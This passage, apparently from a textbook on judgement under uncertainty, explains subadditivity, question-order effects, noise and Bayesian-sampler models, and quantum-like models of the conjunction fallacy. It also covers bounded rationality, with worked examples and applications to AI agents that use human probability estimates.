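People's probability estimates are subadditive if their estimates for the parts of an event add up to more than their estimate for the whole event. Costello and Watts asked students about the weather on a random day in Ireland. Every cold day is either windy or not, so the estimates for "cold and windy" and "cold and not windy" should add up to the estimate for "cold". Across nine pairs of weather events, such sums were too high by about 26 percentage points on average.

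The capacities used for Ellsberg's urn aren't additive either, but a capacity is a deliberate valuation that an agent applies consistently and that reflects its attitude to unknown odds. The values a capacity gives to the parts of an event can sum to less than the value of the whole, as in the urn, or to more, but the definition of a capacity rules out the conjunction fallacy. The judgements in this section are inconsistent reports, and few people would defend them after seeing them side by side.

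### The order of questions

Answers can also depend on what came before. Moreira and Wichert (2017), in *Are Quantum Models for Order Effects Quantum?*, tabulate four Gallup polls, each with about 1,000 respondents. Half of them heard a pair of questions in one order and half in the other. The shares who agreed were:

| Statement | As first question | As second question |
|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton is honest and trustworthy | 50% | 57% |
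| Al Gore is honest and trustworthy | 68% | 60% |
| Newt Gingrich is honest and trustworthy | 41% | 33% |
| Bob Dole is honest and trustworthy | 60% | 64% |
| Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 41% | 53% |
| Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Pete Rose should be eligible for the Hall of Fame | 64% | 52% |
| Joe Jackson should be eligible for the Hall of Fame | 45% | 33% |

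The figures for Clinton and Gore were closer together when each man was asked about second, and the figures for Gingrich and Dole were further apart. These figures are shares of respondents, and nobody stated a probability. They are consistent with probability theory, because a person who has just thought about Gore is in a different situation from one who hasn't. But they count against the idea that people hold a fixed answer which the pollster records.

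Order seems to matter less when people estimate probabilities. In *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (2024), Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues asked 1,162 Americans just before the 2020 US presidential election to estimate the chances that Biden or Trump would win various states. They found almost no systematic difference between the estimates for "A and B" and those for "B and A".

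### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler proposed in *Support Theory* (1994) that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has some support s, a measure of how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of description A against an alternative B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

The main assumption is that unpacking a description into its parts generally increases its support. Judging the parts separately increases their total support further. In an invented example, "homicide" has a support of 20 as a cause of death and "any other cause" has 80, so the judged probability of homicide is 20%. If "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger" has a support of 25, its judged probability is 25/105, or about 24%, although the event is the same. Unpacking the other causes instead might raise their support to 100, and the judged probability of homicide would then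 fall to about 17%.

With only two descriptions, each judged against the other, the probabilities add up to 1 by construction. The theory doesn't specify where support comes from. If it comes partly from resemblance, "bank teller and feminist" can have more support than "bank teller", but it is hard to see why James showed no effect in that case.

### Probability theory plus noise

Costello and Watts think that people estimate probabilities in a sound way but make random errors. In their model, a person recalls a set of past episodes, each carrying a flag for whether the event happened, and reports the share of flags that say it did. She misreads each flag with probability d. If the true share is P, she correctly counts (1 − d)P and wrongly adds d(1 − P), so her average report is

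(1 − 2d)P + d

Random errors therefore pull reports towards 50%. With d = 0.1, someone who should give 1/3 to each of three exclusive events will on average report about 0.37 for each, and the three reports add up to 1.10. For an event and its complement, the errors cancel: 0.8P + 0.1 + 0.8(1 − P) + 0.1 = 1. In general, the reports for n exclusive parts add up to (n − 1)d more than the report for the whole.

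Noise also produces conjunction fallacies, because each report varies around its average. Suppose A has a probability of 10%, "A and B" has 5%, and the person counts 100 flags with d = 0.1. The average reports are 18% and 14%, each with a standard deviation of 3 points. The person will then rank the conjunction higher about one time in seven. If the two events are equally probable, the rate of this error approaches 50% but can't exceed it.

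Costello and Watts tested the model by combining estimates so that the errors should cancel. Probability theory requires

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

and the model gives the same average, since two terms add d and two subtract it. In their first experiment, 83 people judged 12 pairs of weather events, and the average was 0.7 on a 100-point scale, although 49% of the conjunctions involved a fallacy. In the second experiment, with 66 students, four expressions that should leave one d had averages between 22.5 and 26.5, and two that should leave 2d had averages of 48.7 and 52.7. Students with a higher estimated d committed more conjunction fallacies (a correlation of 0.57).

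The cancellation was less exact in the second experiment. The expression above averaged −3.9 and a similar one averaged +3.8. Costello and Watts pooled the two and got −0.01, but each average was more than three standard errors from zero if we treat the answers as independent.

The tests also support only part of the noise model, namely that people's average reports have a straight-line relation to coherent probabilities. If the average report is a + bP for every event, where P is the event's coherent probability, the same expressions come out at 0, a and 2a for any constants a and b. The noise model also requires 2a + b = 1, which one can check only by comparing reports for an event and its complement.

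The value of d is also not a fixed property of people. An average report can't be lower than d, so if d were about 0.25, as in the weather experiment, the average for bank tellers could not have been as low as 9.9%. The Linda result is a further problem because, with a single d, the average for a conjunction can't exceed the average for one of its parts. Costello and Watts later allowed more noise for conjunctions. With that change, the model fits the replication only if people misread "bank teller and feminist" at a rate at least nine percentage points higher than "bank teller".

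### The Bayesian sampler

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, explain the same pull towards 50% without any misreading. Someone who wants to know the chance of hitting a coconut at a village fair may recall or imagine a few throws. If she thinks of one throw and it hits, it would be rash to report 100%. In their model she begins with a prior that treats hits and misses alike, and after S hits in N imagined throws she reports

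(S + β) / (N + 2β)

where β is the strength of the prior. With β = 1, a single hit gives 2/3. The average report is the same as in the noise model if d = β/(N + 2β). For example, β = 1 and eight samples give d = 0.1, and so the same three reports of 0.37.

Estimates from a handful of samples are often too extreme. The prior's distortion makes them more accurate on average if the prior roughly matches how probabilities are distributed in the world, but it also makes them incoherent. Zhu and colleagues think this incoherence matters little, since people who draw new samples for each question would rarely give coherent answers anyway. But they acknowledge that applying the same prior to every question is itself inconsistent, because a uniform prior for "A and B" and for "A and not B" implies a non-uniform one for A. A fully consistent prior would make the average reports coherent, whereas people's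 average reports are incoherent.

To explain higher averages for conjunctions, Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw fewer samples for them because each sample takes more work to check. This assumption fits the Linda replication well. If people think that 3% of women like Linda are bank tellers and that practically all of those are feminists, 12 samples for "bank teller" and 4 for "feminist bank teller" give averages of 9.7 and 18.7. The same numbers of samples also roughly fit the answers about James, giving 18.3 and 16.7, if people think that 13% of men like him are Republicans and hardly any of those are artists. But that is an odd belief about James, and the fit depends on choosing it after the fact.

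### Tests that separate the accounts

The noise model and the Bayesian sampler predict different judgements of conditional probability. Suppose someone thinks that 10% of days are icy and that exactly the same days are frosty, and she is asked how likely ice is on a frosty day. Let d = 0.1. In the noise model, she counts the days she reads as both icy and frosty and divides by the days she reads as frosty, many of which she has misread, so her average answer is 50%. In the Bayesian sampler, she imagines only frosty days, and her average answer is 90%.

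Zhu and colleagues tested a consequence of this difference. If we combine her reports by the law of total probability,

P(icy | frosty) × P(frosty) + P(icy | not frosty) × P(not frosty) − P(icy)

the noise model gives 0 on average, whereas the sampler gives about +6 percentage points. For two equally linked events with a probability of 90%, the sampler gives −6. Zhu and colleagues used "icy" and "frosty" as the unlikely pair and "normal" and "typical" as the likely one, and computed four expressions of this kind for each pair. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicts. It also gave the better fit to the average answers of 40 of the 59 participants, and of 52 of 84 in another experiment with more loosely related weather.

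However, when Zhu and colleagues fitted the full spread of answers, the sampler did better only if people drew few samples. With 24 or more samples allowed, the noise model fitted more people in the second experiment. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* proposes a way to estimate the number of samples from how much a person's repeated answers vary. A noise model restricted to the frosty days would also match the sampler's averages, so these results mainly count against one way of computing conditional probabilities.

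Unlike the simple noise and sampling models, support theory allows the wording of a question to change the answer when the event stays the same. Some experimenters ask a single question about death from "heart attack, cancer and other natural causes" and compare the estimates with those for "natural causes". Support theory predicts higher estimates for the longer description. Zhu and colleagues report that this happens when the examples are typical, but that estimates can fall when the examples are rare, which contradicts the theory's basic assumption. They suggest that the examples determine where people start their mental search. In *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler*, Zhu, Sundh and colleagues (2023) developed a version of the sampling model in which each sample depends on the one before.

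The election study tested all of these accounts on complementary events. Each participant made 78 estimates, including the chance that Biden would win a state and the chance that Trump would. In 72.1% of these pairs, the two estimates added up to more than 100%. Neither the noise model nor the Bayesian sampler allows the average sum to exceed 100%. Huang and colleagues explain the excess with a model that combines sampling with the probability rules of quantum theory.

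Support theory is consistent with the excess if people judged each candidate's victory against a vague "doesn't win". Suppose that "Biden wins" and "Trump wins" each have support of 50, but "Biden doesn't win" and "Trump doesn't win" each have only 40 because they don't name the rival. Each candidate's probability of winning is then 50/90, or 56%, and the two probabilities add up to 111%. Testing this explanation would require asking about "Biden doesn't win" as well, but the study did not include that question. Most earlier experiments with explicit negations found sums close to 100%.

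Careless answers may also be part of the explanation. In the same study, 59.4% of conjunctions got a higher estimate than at least one of their parts, and 36.7% got a higher estimate than both. If the three estimates were unrelated numbers, these figures would be 67% and 33%. In Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues (2024), *Cognitive reflection and Normality Identities*, the sum of the estimates for an event and its complement is about 8.5 percentage points lower for each extra correct answer on a three-question test of reflective thinking. But random answers would push the sums above 100% only if people favoured the upper half of the scale.

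Even participants who got all three questions wrong had averages near zero on Costello and Watts's first expression, and the excess was again about twice as large in the expressions with two leftover terms as in those with one. Any straight line would give these results, but the election data conflict with the requirement that the line treat an event and its complement symmetrically.

### Using people's estimates in an agent

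Suppose a delivery robot asks its dispatchers for the chances that a route is clear, partly blocked or closed. Their average reports are 74%, 18% and 18%, which add up to 110%. The obvious repair is to divide each by 1.10, giving 67%, 16% and 16%. If the noise model is right with d = 0.1, that is wrong. The robot should invert the formula:

P = (report − d) / (1 − 2d)

This gives 80%, 10% and 10%. Averaging many reports reduces the scatter but leaves the pull towards 50%, so the robot needs both steps. It can estimate d for each dispatcher with questions like those about cold and windy days. In Costello and Watts's data, six such estimates for the same person agreed fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.79. The questions should be similar to the ones the robot needs answered, since d varies so much between tasks.

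If the dispatchers are Bayesian samplers, a single report is already a sensible estimate, and inverting it would bring back the extreme values that the prior was there to prevent. The correction is needed when the robot combines reports. Suppose ten dispatchers each imagine eight trips, none of which meets a closure, and with β = 1 each reports 10%. Together they have imagined 80 trips without a closure, so a single prior applied to all of them gives 1/82, or about 1%. Averaging the reports would leave the estimate at 10% because it counts the prior ten times. (If the dispatchers all remember the same few trips, 1% is far too confident.)

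No such formula can correct an error caused by wording, because the size of the error depends on the robot's wording. The robot should instead ask better questions. It can state the alternatives explicitly, describe them in similar detail, and have the dispatcher divide 100 points among them. It should also ask for the probabilities of "closed" and "not closed" in those words. If these two probabilities add up to 100% but the three-way reports don't, the straight-line correction is reasonable. If naming an alternative separately raises the total above 100%, the wording is the more likely cause.

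The robot shouldn't assume that its users err as a language model does. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026) found that, on the election questions, GPT-5's probabilities for complementary events added up to very close to 100%. The robot can vary the order of questions between dispatchers to detect an order effect, but averaging the answers from the two orders won't necessarily recover an opinion that anyone held beforehand. To learn what a dispatcher thinks about one bridge without a comparison in mind, the robot should ask about that bridge first.

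## Quantum-like models of judgement and choice

Quantum-like models use the mathematics of quantum theory to describe how people judge and choose. They don't assume that the brain relies on quantum physics, and they run on ordinary computers. Their supporters treat order effects, the conjunction fallacy and the disjunction effect as one phenomenon, in which considering one question changes a person's answer to another. Quantum-like models change the rules of probability, whereas noise and sampling accounts keep them and attribute the errors to how people recall or imagine events. An AI agent that adopted quantum-like models would therefore need a different method of inference, at least when it reasons about people.

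### Beliefs as arrows

The simplest model represents a person's beliefs by an arrow of length 1 and a yes-or-no question by a pair of perpendicular axes, one for each answer. The probability of an answer is the squared length of the arrow's projection onto that answer's axis, and by Pythagoras's theorem the two probabilities add up to 1. Once the person has answered, the arrow lies along the axis of that answer. A second question has its own pair of axes, which can be at an angle to the first pair.

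Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2018), in *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy*, set out how supporters apply this to Linda. Suppose (the angles are invented) that someone who has read about Linda has an arrow 20° from "feminist" and 70° from "bank teller", with the "feminist" axis in between:

- Bank teller: cos² 70° = 0.117
- Feminist: cos² 20° = 0.883
- Bank teller, after a yes to feminist: cos² 50° = 0.413
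- Yes to feminist, then yes to bank teller: 0.883 × 0.413 = 0.365

The model assumes that people judge a conjunction by considering its more likely part first. "Feminist and bank teller" therefore gets a probability of 0.365, about three times that of "bank teller" alone. In the opposite order, the probability of answering yes to both questions is 0.117 × 0.413 = 0.048. If the order of the questions made no difference, the model could not produce the conjunction fallacy.

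### The interference term

If the person first answers the feminist question, yes or no, the probability of a yes to the bank teller question is 0.365 + 0.069, or about 0.43. Without the feminist question, it is 0.117. The law of total probability would make the two probabilities equal.

The gap comes from when the model squares the lengths. The arrow is the sum of a piece along "feminist" and a piece along "not feminist", whose projections onto the "bank teller" axis are 0.604 and −0.262. If the person never answers the feminist question, the model adds the projections and then squares the sum, which gives 0.342² = 0.117. If the person does answer it, the model squares each projection before adding them. The difference is the cross term, 2 × 0.604 × (−0.262), or about −0.32, which researchers call interference.

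Most models use complex numbers, so that the two contributions, called amplitudes, can meet at any angle θ instead of only adding or subtracting. For Tversky and Shafir's gamble, the formula becomes

P(accept) = P(win) × P(accept | win) + P(lose) × P(accept | lose) + 2√(P(win) × P(accept | win) × P(lose) × P(accept | lose)) × cos θ

The first two terms are the law of total probability, and the third, the interference term, is zero at θ = 90°. With even odds and acceptance rates of 69% and 57%, the first two terms add up to 0.63. Only 38% accepted while waiting, so the interference term must be −0.25. The factor in front of cos θ is 0.627, which gives cos θ ≈ −0.40 and an angle of about 113°.

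The one free angle was fitted to a single number, and adjusting it would have matched any other acceptance rate above 0.3%. The correction is also needed only if the 38% should equal 63%, and Gelastopoulos and Le Mens showed that no law of probability requires this.

The two-axis model cannot produce these figures, because it requires the chances of accepting after a win and after a loss to add up to 100%, and here they add up to 126%. A modeller therefore has to use a space with more dimensions or rescale the results.

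### Quantum-like Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows. Each variable has a table giving the probabilities of its values for every combination of values of the variables that directly influence it. To find the probability that a variable has a given value, a program multiplies the table entries in each possible case and adds the products for the cases with that value. Moreira and Wichert (2016), in *Quantum-Like Bayesian Networks for Modeling Decision Making*, replace each probability with an amplitude, a number whose squared size is the probability. Their program multiplies the amplitudes in each case, adds the products for the cases with the same value, squares the size of the sum, and rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to 1. If every other variable has been observed, only one case remains for each value, and the network gives the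 ordinary result.

Rescaling has a large effect on the probability of accepting the gamble. At 113°, the unscaled figures are 0.38 for accepting and 0.22 for refusing, and rescaling turns the 0.38 back into 63%. Getting 38% after rescaling requires an angle of about 178.5°. The result is also very sensitive to the angle, with 180° giving 37% and 172° giving 51%.

Moreira and Wichert wanted a network that could predict new results, so they needed a rule for choosing the angle in advance. They illustrate theirs with averages from several prisoner's dilemma experiments, in which 87% defected against a known defector and 74% against a known cooperator. If the opponent's two moves are equally likely, the probabilities of the four cases are:

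| | Opponent defects | Opponent cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Player defects | 0.435 | 0.370 |
| Player cooperates | 0.065 | 0.130 |

Moreira and Wichert treat each row as an arrow in a plane. The two arrows are 23° apart, and the rule subtracts this from 180° to get 157°. The network then predicts that 72% of players will defect without knowing the opponent's move, compared with 64% in the experiments. For other shapes of the triangle formed by the two arrows, the rule subtracts half the angle or nothing. Moreira and Wichert chose the cut-offs between these cases by looking at experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and the gamble, the same two games on which they then tested the rule.

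They report an average error of 6.3% across seven published results, whereas simply averaging the two known rates gives an error of about 32%. But the 6.3% includes a prediction of 41% for one gamble where, by their own account, no angle can bring the network below 46%. Using 46% raises the average error to 8%. Across the seven prisoner's dilemma games of Li and Taplin, the rule's average error is 6.4%. Taking the average of the two known rates and subtracting ten percentage points gives 6.3%. (Ten points is also a figure chosen after seeing the data, and it does much worse on the first set of results, with an error of 15%.)

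The rule always pushes the angle towards 180°, because Moreira and Wichert designed it for experiments in which not knowing the outcome lowers the rate. With known rates of 69% and 57%, the network cannot predict a rate above about 63% at any angle. It also could not reproduce the reversed disjunction effect that Broekaert and colleagues found, whatever the angle.

A network with N unobserved yes-or-no variables has 2^N angles. Ten variables need 1,024 angles, and the interference term then has a separate part for each of more than 500,000 pairs of cases. A classical network can also need exponentially many numbers, but someone who observes the variables can estimate those numbers from frequencies. The angles can't be estimated from such data, because interference disappears once the variables have been observed. *Quantum Probabilistic Models Revisited*, which compares several models of this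 type, concludes that they can handle only very small decision problems and warns that rules for setting the angles can give completely inaccurate results.

### Interference in expected utility

An influence diagram adds actions and utilities to a Bayesian network, so that a program can use it to choose. In the quantum-like version that Moreira and Wichert (2018), in *Introducing Quantum-Like Influence Diagrams for Violations of the Sure Thing Principle*, propose, the value of an action with two possible outcomes is

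w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + I × U₁ × U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the utilities, w₁ and w₂ are their probability weights and I is the interference term. They take the angle from a fit to the observed share of defectors.

In Shafir and Tversky's game, defecting earns 30 points against a defector and 85 against a cooperator, and cooperating earns 25 or 75. For a player whom the diagram labels risk averse, I is about −0.855. The last row of the table is an additional calculation with the same formula:

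| | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Without interference | 50 | 44 |
| With interference, payoffs in points | −2,130 | −1,559 |
| With interference, payoffs in hundreds of points | 0.284 | 0.276 |

If we count the payoffs in points, interference makes cooperation the better choice, as Moreira and Wichert intended, because the interference term I is negative and multiplies the product of the payoffs, which is larger for defecting. If we count the same payoffs in hundreds of points, defecting is better again. Moreira and Wichert say that they keep expected utility under its classical definition, but the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary, and changing it never changes what an expected-utility maximiser does. An agent built on this formula could reverse its decision because a programmer switched from cents to dollars.

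### Quantum logic for financial AI

Bagarello, Gargano and Khrennikova (2025), in *From Classical Rationality to Contextual Reasoning*, argue that financial AI should use quantum logic. Trading systems and robo-advisers have to anticipate investors, who often don't update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Some react too little to company news, while others count the same information twice. Bagarello and colleagues describe this as bounded rationality and argue that AI systems would do better if they processed information in a similar way to these investors.

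One illustration is an investor with two risky assets. She is undecided about both prices until she considers them, one after the other. Once she has seen the first price fall, her belief arrow lies along the "fall" axis, and the angle between that axis and the axes for the second asset determines what she expects next. Considering the assets in the opposite order can lead to different expectations.

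Bagarello and colleagues do not fit this model to any investors' choices, and it does not match all the behaviour they start from. In the two-asset example, the investor's expectation for the second asset depends only on what she has just seen of the first, not on her original beliefs. Someone who underreacts to news does the opposite and holds on to old beliefs too long. A more elaborate quantum-like model might allow for underreaction, but the evidence would then have to support that model.

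They also discuss results for quantum computers and quantum machine learning. Google's Sycamore processor took 200 seconds to do a calculation that the company estimated would take a conventional machine 10,000 years, although critics they cite question that comparison. Other studies report faster methods for calculating market risk, and a partly quantum neural network that forecast Chinese share indices better than conventional networks did. These results, if they hold up, are reasons to use quantum hardware or algorithms, but they are not evidence about how investors think. The quantum-like model of the Linda problem can be calculated without a quantum computer, and a quantum computer can also calculate ordinary expected utilities.

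Bagarello and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable whether AI should imitate people's non-classical reasoning or correct it. A system that predicts investors well could still use Bayesian rules to advise them or trade for them. To support imitating human reasoning in the system's own decisions, their argument would need evidence that this leads to better decisions, and their illustrations don't provide any.

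### The QQ equality

The best evidence for quantum-like models comes from opinion polls. In the two-axis model, let δ be the angle between "yes" to one question and "yes" to the other. After answering the first question, whether yes or no, a person gives the same answer to the second with probability cos² δ. The two answers therefore match with probability cos² δ, whatever the person believed beforehand and whichever question comes first.

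The psychologists Wang and Busemeyer showed that the order makes no difference to the share of matching answers in larger spaces either, where an answer can be a plane or something bigger instead of a single axis. They called this the quantum question equality, or QQ equality:

P(A yes, then B yes) + P(A no, then B no) = P(B yes, then A yes) + P(B no, then A no)

In the Gallup poll on Bill Clinton and Al Gore, for example, 49% called both men honest when the question about Clinton came first, and 56% did when the question about Gore came first. If the equality holds, the share who called neither man honest must have been about seven points lower when the Gore question came first.

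This prediction has no adjustable parameters. The researchers who derived it from the theory then found, with colleagues, that it fitted 70 US national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 respondents. That is much better evidence than fitting an angle to a single acceptance rate.

Tull and Ozawa (2026), in *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories*, point out that a classical model with no order effects also satisfies the equality, because swapping the questions then changes nothing. The equality is therefore informative only when there is also an order effect, and even then classical explanations are possible. Suppose that some respondents have fixed opinions on both questions and the rest repeat their first answer. The second group causes an order effect, since their answers depend on which question comes first. But their two answers always match, and the order doesn't affect the first group,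 so the equality holds exactly. This model has too many adjustable parameters to be a good theory of polls, but it shows that ordinary probabilities can produce the pattern.

### Where the predictions fail

The two-axis model makes a stronger prediction about the same surveys. Since the angle between two axes is the same in both directions, the share of people who say yes to B after saying yes to A must equal the share who say yes to A after saying yes to B. The share who say no to the second question after saying no to the first must also have this value, whichever question comes first. Physicists call this property reciprocity.

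The requirement is implausible for many pairs of questions. One of the surveys asked whether a married woman who wants no more children should be able to get a legal abortion, and whether a woman should be able to get one if the baby is likely to have a serious defect. Presumably most people who say yes to the first will also say yes to the second, but many who say yes to the second will say no to the first.

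Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci (2016), in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect*, checked reciprocity in 72 data sets. Nearly all were national surveys, and they included the data sets that supported the QQ equality. Reciprocity failed in 65. The other seven showed no significant order effect, so a classical model could explain them. The two-axis model was not both necessary and adequate for any of the 72.

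Supporters of quantum-like models had expected this and mostly used the two-axis version as an illustration. When a plane or a larger space represents an answer, the QQ equality must still hold but reciprocity need not. These larger models have more adjustable parameters, but their supporters often don't say how many dimensions a given set of data requires. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues therefore leave open whether a larger model would fit, and call for more tests of them.

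Their later study tested the account of the conjunction fallacy, including its larger versions. They gave French students descriptions of Linda and three other characters from earlier experiments and asked two yes-or-no questions about each, in one order or the other. For Linda, the results from the 354 unpaid students were:

| | Bank teller asked first | Feminist asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to bank teller | 8% | 7% |
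| Yes to feminist | 56% | 33% |
| Yes to both | 4% | 3% |
| One yes and one no | 55% | 35% |

The answers show a clear order effect, but the QQ equality requires the figures in the last row to be the same, and they differ by far too much for chance. The fallacy doesn't appear either. The quantum-like account requires two yeses in the feminist-first order (3%) to be more common than a yes to the bank teller question when it came first (8%). In a second, paid group of 302 students, two yeses were slightly more common (4 of 147 against 2 of 155), but these numbers are too small to be much evidence of the fallacy.

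Reciprocity failed in all seven tasks in the study. In two tasks, Boyer-Kassem and colleagues ruled out an order effect of more than about ten percentage points, although quantum-like models of this kind can produce the fallacy only with some order effect. After a strict correction for multiple tests, they rejected the QQ equality only in the task shown above. Without that correction, they would also have rejected it in two others.

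The quantum-like account explains how people judge likelihood by supposing that they silently answer the two questions in turn, and it applies the same model to explicit answers in polls. A supporter could still argue that judging how likely something is differs from answering yes or no aloud, but the theory would then lose much of its generality.

Repeated questions are another problem for these models. With the angles used for Linda above, a person who says that Linda is a feminist and then answers the bank teller question would have only a 52% chance of giving the same answer about feminism if asked again, although people usually remember what they have just said. Tull and Ozawa note that models of this kind can't combine order effects with stable answers to a repeated question.

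More general quantum models avoid the problem by letting an answer change the person's state in other ways, but they no longer imply the QQ equality, the theory's most successful prediction.

### Classical models in which answering changes the state

Several papers that propose quantum-like models say that no classical model can explain the data. The classical models they reject usually assume that answering a question reveals a belief without changing it, or that a person who doesn't know an outcome behaves like a mixture of people who do, but neither assumption is part of probability theory.

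Tull and Ozawa prove that a classical Markov model can fit essentially any data on sequences of decisions if it allows answering to change the person's state. In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present one. In one of their examples, people looked at faces and chose whether to attack or withdraw. They attacked 69% of the time when that was their only decision, and 59% of the time when they first had to classify the face as a good guy or a bad guy.

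A quantum-like model fits this with an angle of about 75°. A classical model needs three states:

- Not yet classified: the person attacks with probability 69%.
- Classified as good, which happens 17% of the time: the person attacks with probability 41%.
- Classified as bad, which happens 83% of the time: the person attacks with probability 63%.

The last two states give 0.17 × 41% + 0.83 × 63%, or 59%. For the gamble, the states would be "won", "lost" and "waiting". An AI agent can use a model like this with its existing Bayesian methods by treating the person's state as another unknown variable.

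A model that can fit anything explains nothing on its own. Quantum-like models have a reasonable defence against this objection, because they can fail and can describe some data with fewer adjustable numbers. For example, no angle fits another set of data from the face experiment. A pair of survey questions asked in both orders gives six independent frequencies to explain, three for each order, but the two-axis model needs only three numbers: the chance of a yes to each question when it comes first, and the chance that the second answer matches the first.

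Simplicity would be a good reason to prefer that model if it fitted the survey data, but it doesn't. In the gamble, the quantum-like model doesn't have this advantage, because it replaces one acceptance rate with one angle. To justify preferring the larger models, researchers would have to show that they predict new data better than classical models with a similar number of adjustable parameters. The QQ equality provides some initial evidence, although the result for Linda suggests that the equality doesn't hold for every pair of questions.

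To rule out classical models altogether, Tull and Ozawa propose looking at decisions that people make side by side instead of in sequence. The test would use a Bell inequality, which physicists use to show that certain measurements on pairs of particles have no classical explanation of this kind. Suppose that one part of a task poses question A or A′ and another part poses B or B′. Score each yes as +1 and each no as −1, and let E(A, B) be the average product of the two answers. If the answers to all four questions are settled in advance, and neither part affects the other, then

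E(A, B) + E(A, B′) + E(A′, B) − E(A′, B′) ≤ 2

For any one person, the left-hand side is A × (B + B′) + A′ × (B − B′). One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the total can't exceed 2, and neither can the average. The limit is the same if chance affects the answers separately in each part. Quantum theory allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83.

When a psychologist puts both questions to the same person, one question may influence the answer to the other. Physicists can prevent the equivalent influence between two particles by keeping them far apart. If hearing B instead of B′ changes how someone understands A, a classical mind could exceed the limit. A convincing test would therefore have to show that the choice of one question doesn't affect the answer to the other, and even then some hidden influence might remain.

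## Bounded rationality as choice with limited computation

An agent that maximises expected utility has to work out what each action is worth, and the standard theory assumes that this takes no time or effort. Theories of bounded rationality in the stricter sense keep expected utility as the goal but count the time and effort of thinking against it. Unlike quantum-like models, they don't change the rules of probability. Some apparent errors may then be the best an agent can do with the computation it has.

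### Satisficing as a stopping rule

Simon's house seller, who takes the first offer of at least $15,000, is following a stopping rule. One way to set the acceptable price is to weigh the cost of waiting against the likely gain. Suppose each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. If the seller already has an offer of t, the next one beats it with probability (20,000 − t)/10,000, and by (20,000 − t)/2 on average. Waiting is worthwhile only if the product of the two exceeds the cost c of waiting for another offer:

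(20,000 − t)² / 20,000 > c

If waiting costs $1,250 per offer, the seller should accept any offer of $15,000 or more, but if it costs $200, the seller should hold out for at least $18,000. More generally, *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) cites a result by Caplin and colleagues that satisficing with an adjustable threshold is the best strategy for certain problems in which information is costly.

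This calculation requires knowing the distribution of offers, though, which Simon's seller did not need to know. Researchers still disagree about whether satisficing is optimisation with search costs or an alternative to it.

### The best program for a given machine

A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would find the best move, but it might take 10⁵⁰ times longer than the game allows. Before each move, it could instead work out which calculations are worth doing, but that is also a calculation, and often a harder one than choosing the move.

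In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, proposed judging programs instead of individual actions or calculations. For a machine M and a set of environments E with given probabilities, the bounded-optimal program is

l* = argmax over l in L(M) of V(l, M, E)

where L(M) is the set of programs that M can run and V is the expected utility of running one of them. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs, so at least one of them must have the best expected score in chess tournaments. Some program therefore meets the standard, even if nobody knows which.

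Russell and Subramanian found the best programs for a simpler machine, a mail sorter that must read each address before the next letter arrives. Suppose it has a quick method that takes 1 second and sorts 40% of letters correctly, and a slow one that takes 5 seconds and sorts 90% correctly (the numbers are invented). If the time limit is known, the machine should run the most accurate method that finishes in time. If each second carries a fixed penalty instead, it should run the method with the highest accuracy after subtracting the total penalty.

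If the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next 10 seconds, running both methods is better:

- Quick method only: 0.9 × 40% = 36% sorted correctly
- Slow method only: 0.5 × 90% = 45%
- Quick, then slow: 0.5 × 40% + 0.4 × 90% = 56%

One can interrupt the last program at any point after the first second and use its best answer so far. Computer scientists call such a procedure an anytime algorithm.

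The sorter doesn't calculate expected utilities while it runs. In this framework the utility function belongs to the designer, and the program need not contain one. An engineer can therefore use expected utility to choose a program that doesn't explicitly maximize it.

### Resource-rational analysis and anchoring

Lieder and Griffiths apply the same idea to people. They look for the mental strategy h that maximises

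expected utility of the result of h − expected cost of carrying out h

among the strategies a human brain can use. A researcher first specifies the problem, the available mental operations and their costs, then derives the best strategy and compares its predictions with what people do. If the predictions fail, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the process.

One bias they derive in this way is anchoring, people's tendency to keep their numerical estimates too close to the number they started from. Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman (2012), in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, suppose that people start at the anchor and make random adjustments, keeping or rejecting each one by a rule that would eventually lead to the correct Bayesian answer. If they stop early to save time, their estimates are still biased towards the anchor.

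A simplified version shows how the costs determine the bias. Someone starts at 60, and unlimited thought would lead to an estimate of 100. Each adjustment closes a fifth of the remaining gap, each unit of error costs 1 cent, and each adjustment takes 2 cents' worth of time. Another adjustment is worthwhile as long as the gap exceeds 10, so the person stops after seven adjustments, at about 92. If time costs twice as much, the person stops after four, at about 84. If errors cost twice as much instead, the person stops after ten, at about 96.

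Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2017) tested these predictions in two experiments. People adjusted less when the penalty for taking time was higher, and more when the penalty for errors was higher, whether they generated the anchor themselves or the experimenter provided it. This is good evidence because the experimenters changed the penalties directly instead of inferring them from the bias. A related prediction is that people who have just woken up should find adjustment harder and so show more anchoring, but *Anchoring and Sleep Inertia* found no such increase in people woken at night.

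The same mechanism may explain other biases. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* describes a model in which a learner who takes few samples stays close to the starting point. This produces anchoring when someone else supplies the starting point, and a tendency to repeat answers when the learner starts from their own previous answer.

People don't make perfect use of their resources. Lieder and Griffiths report that people's planning in one set of experiments achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time spent making it. In a task where people earned points by judging which way dots were moving, they deliberated for too long.

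### A cost for leaving the default

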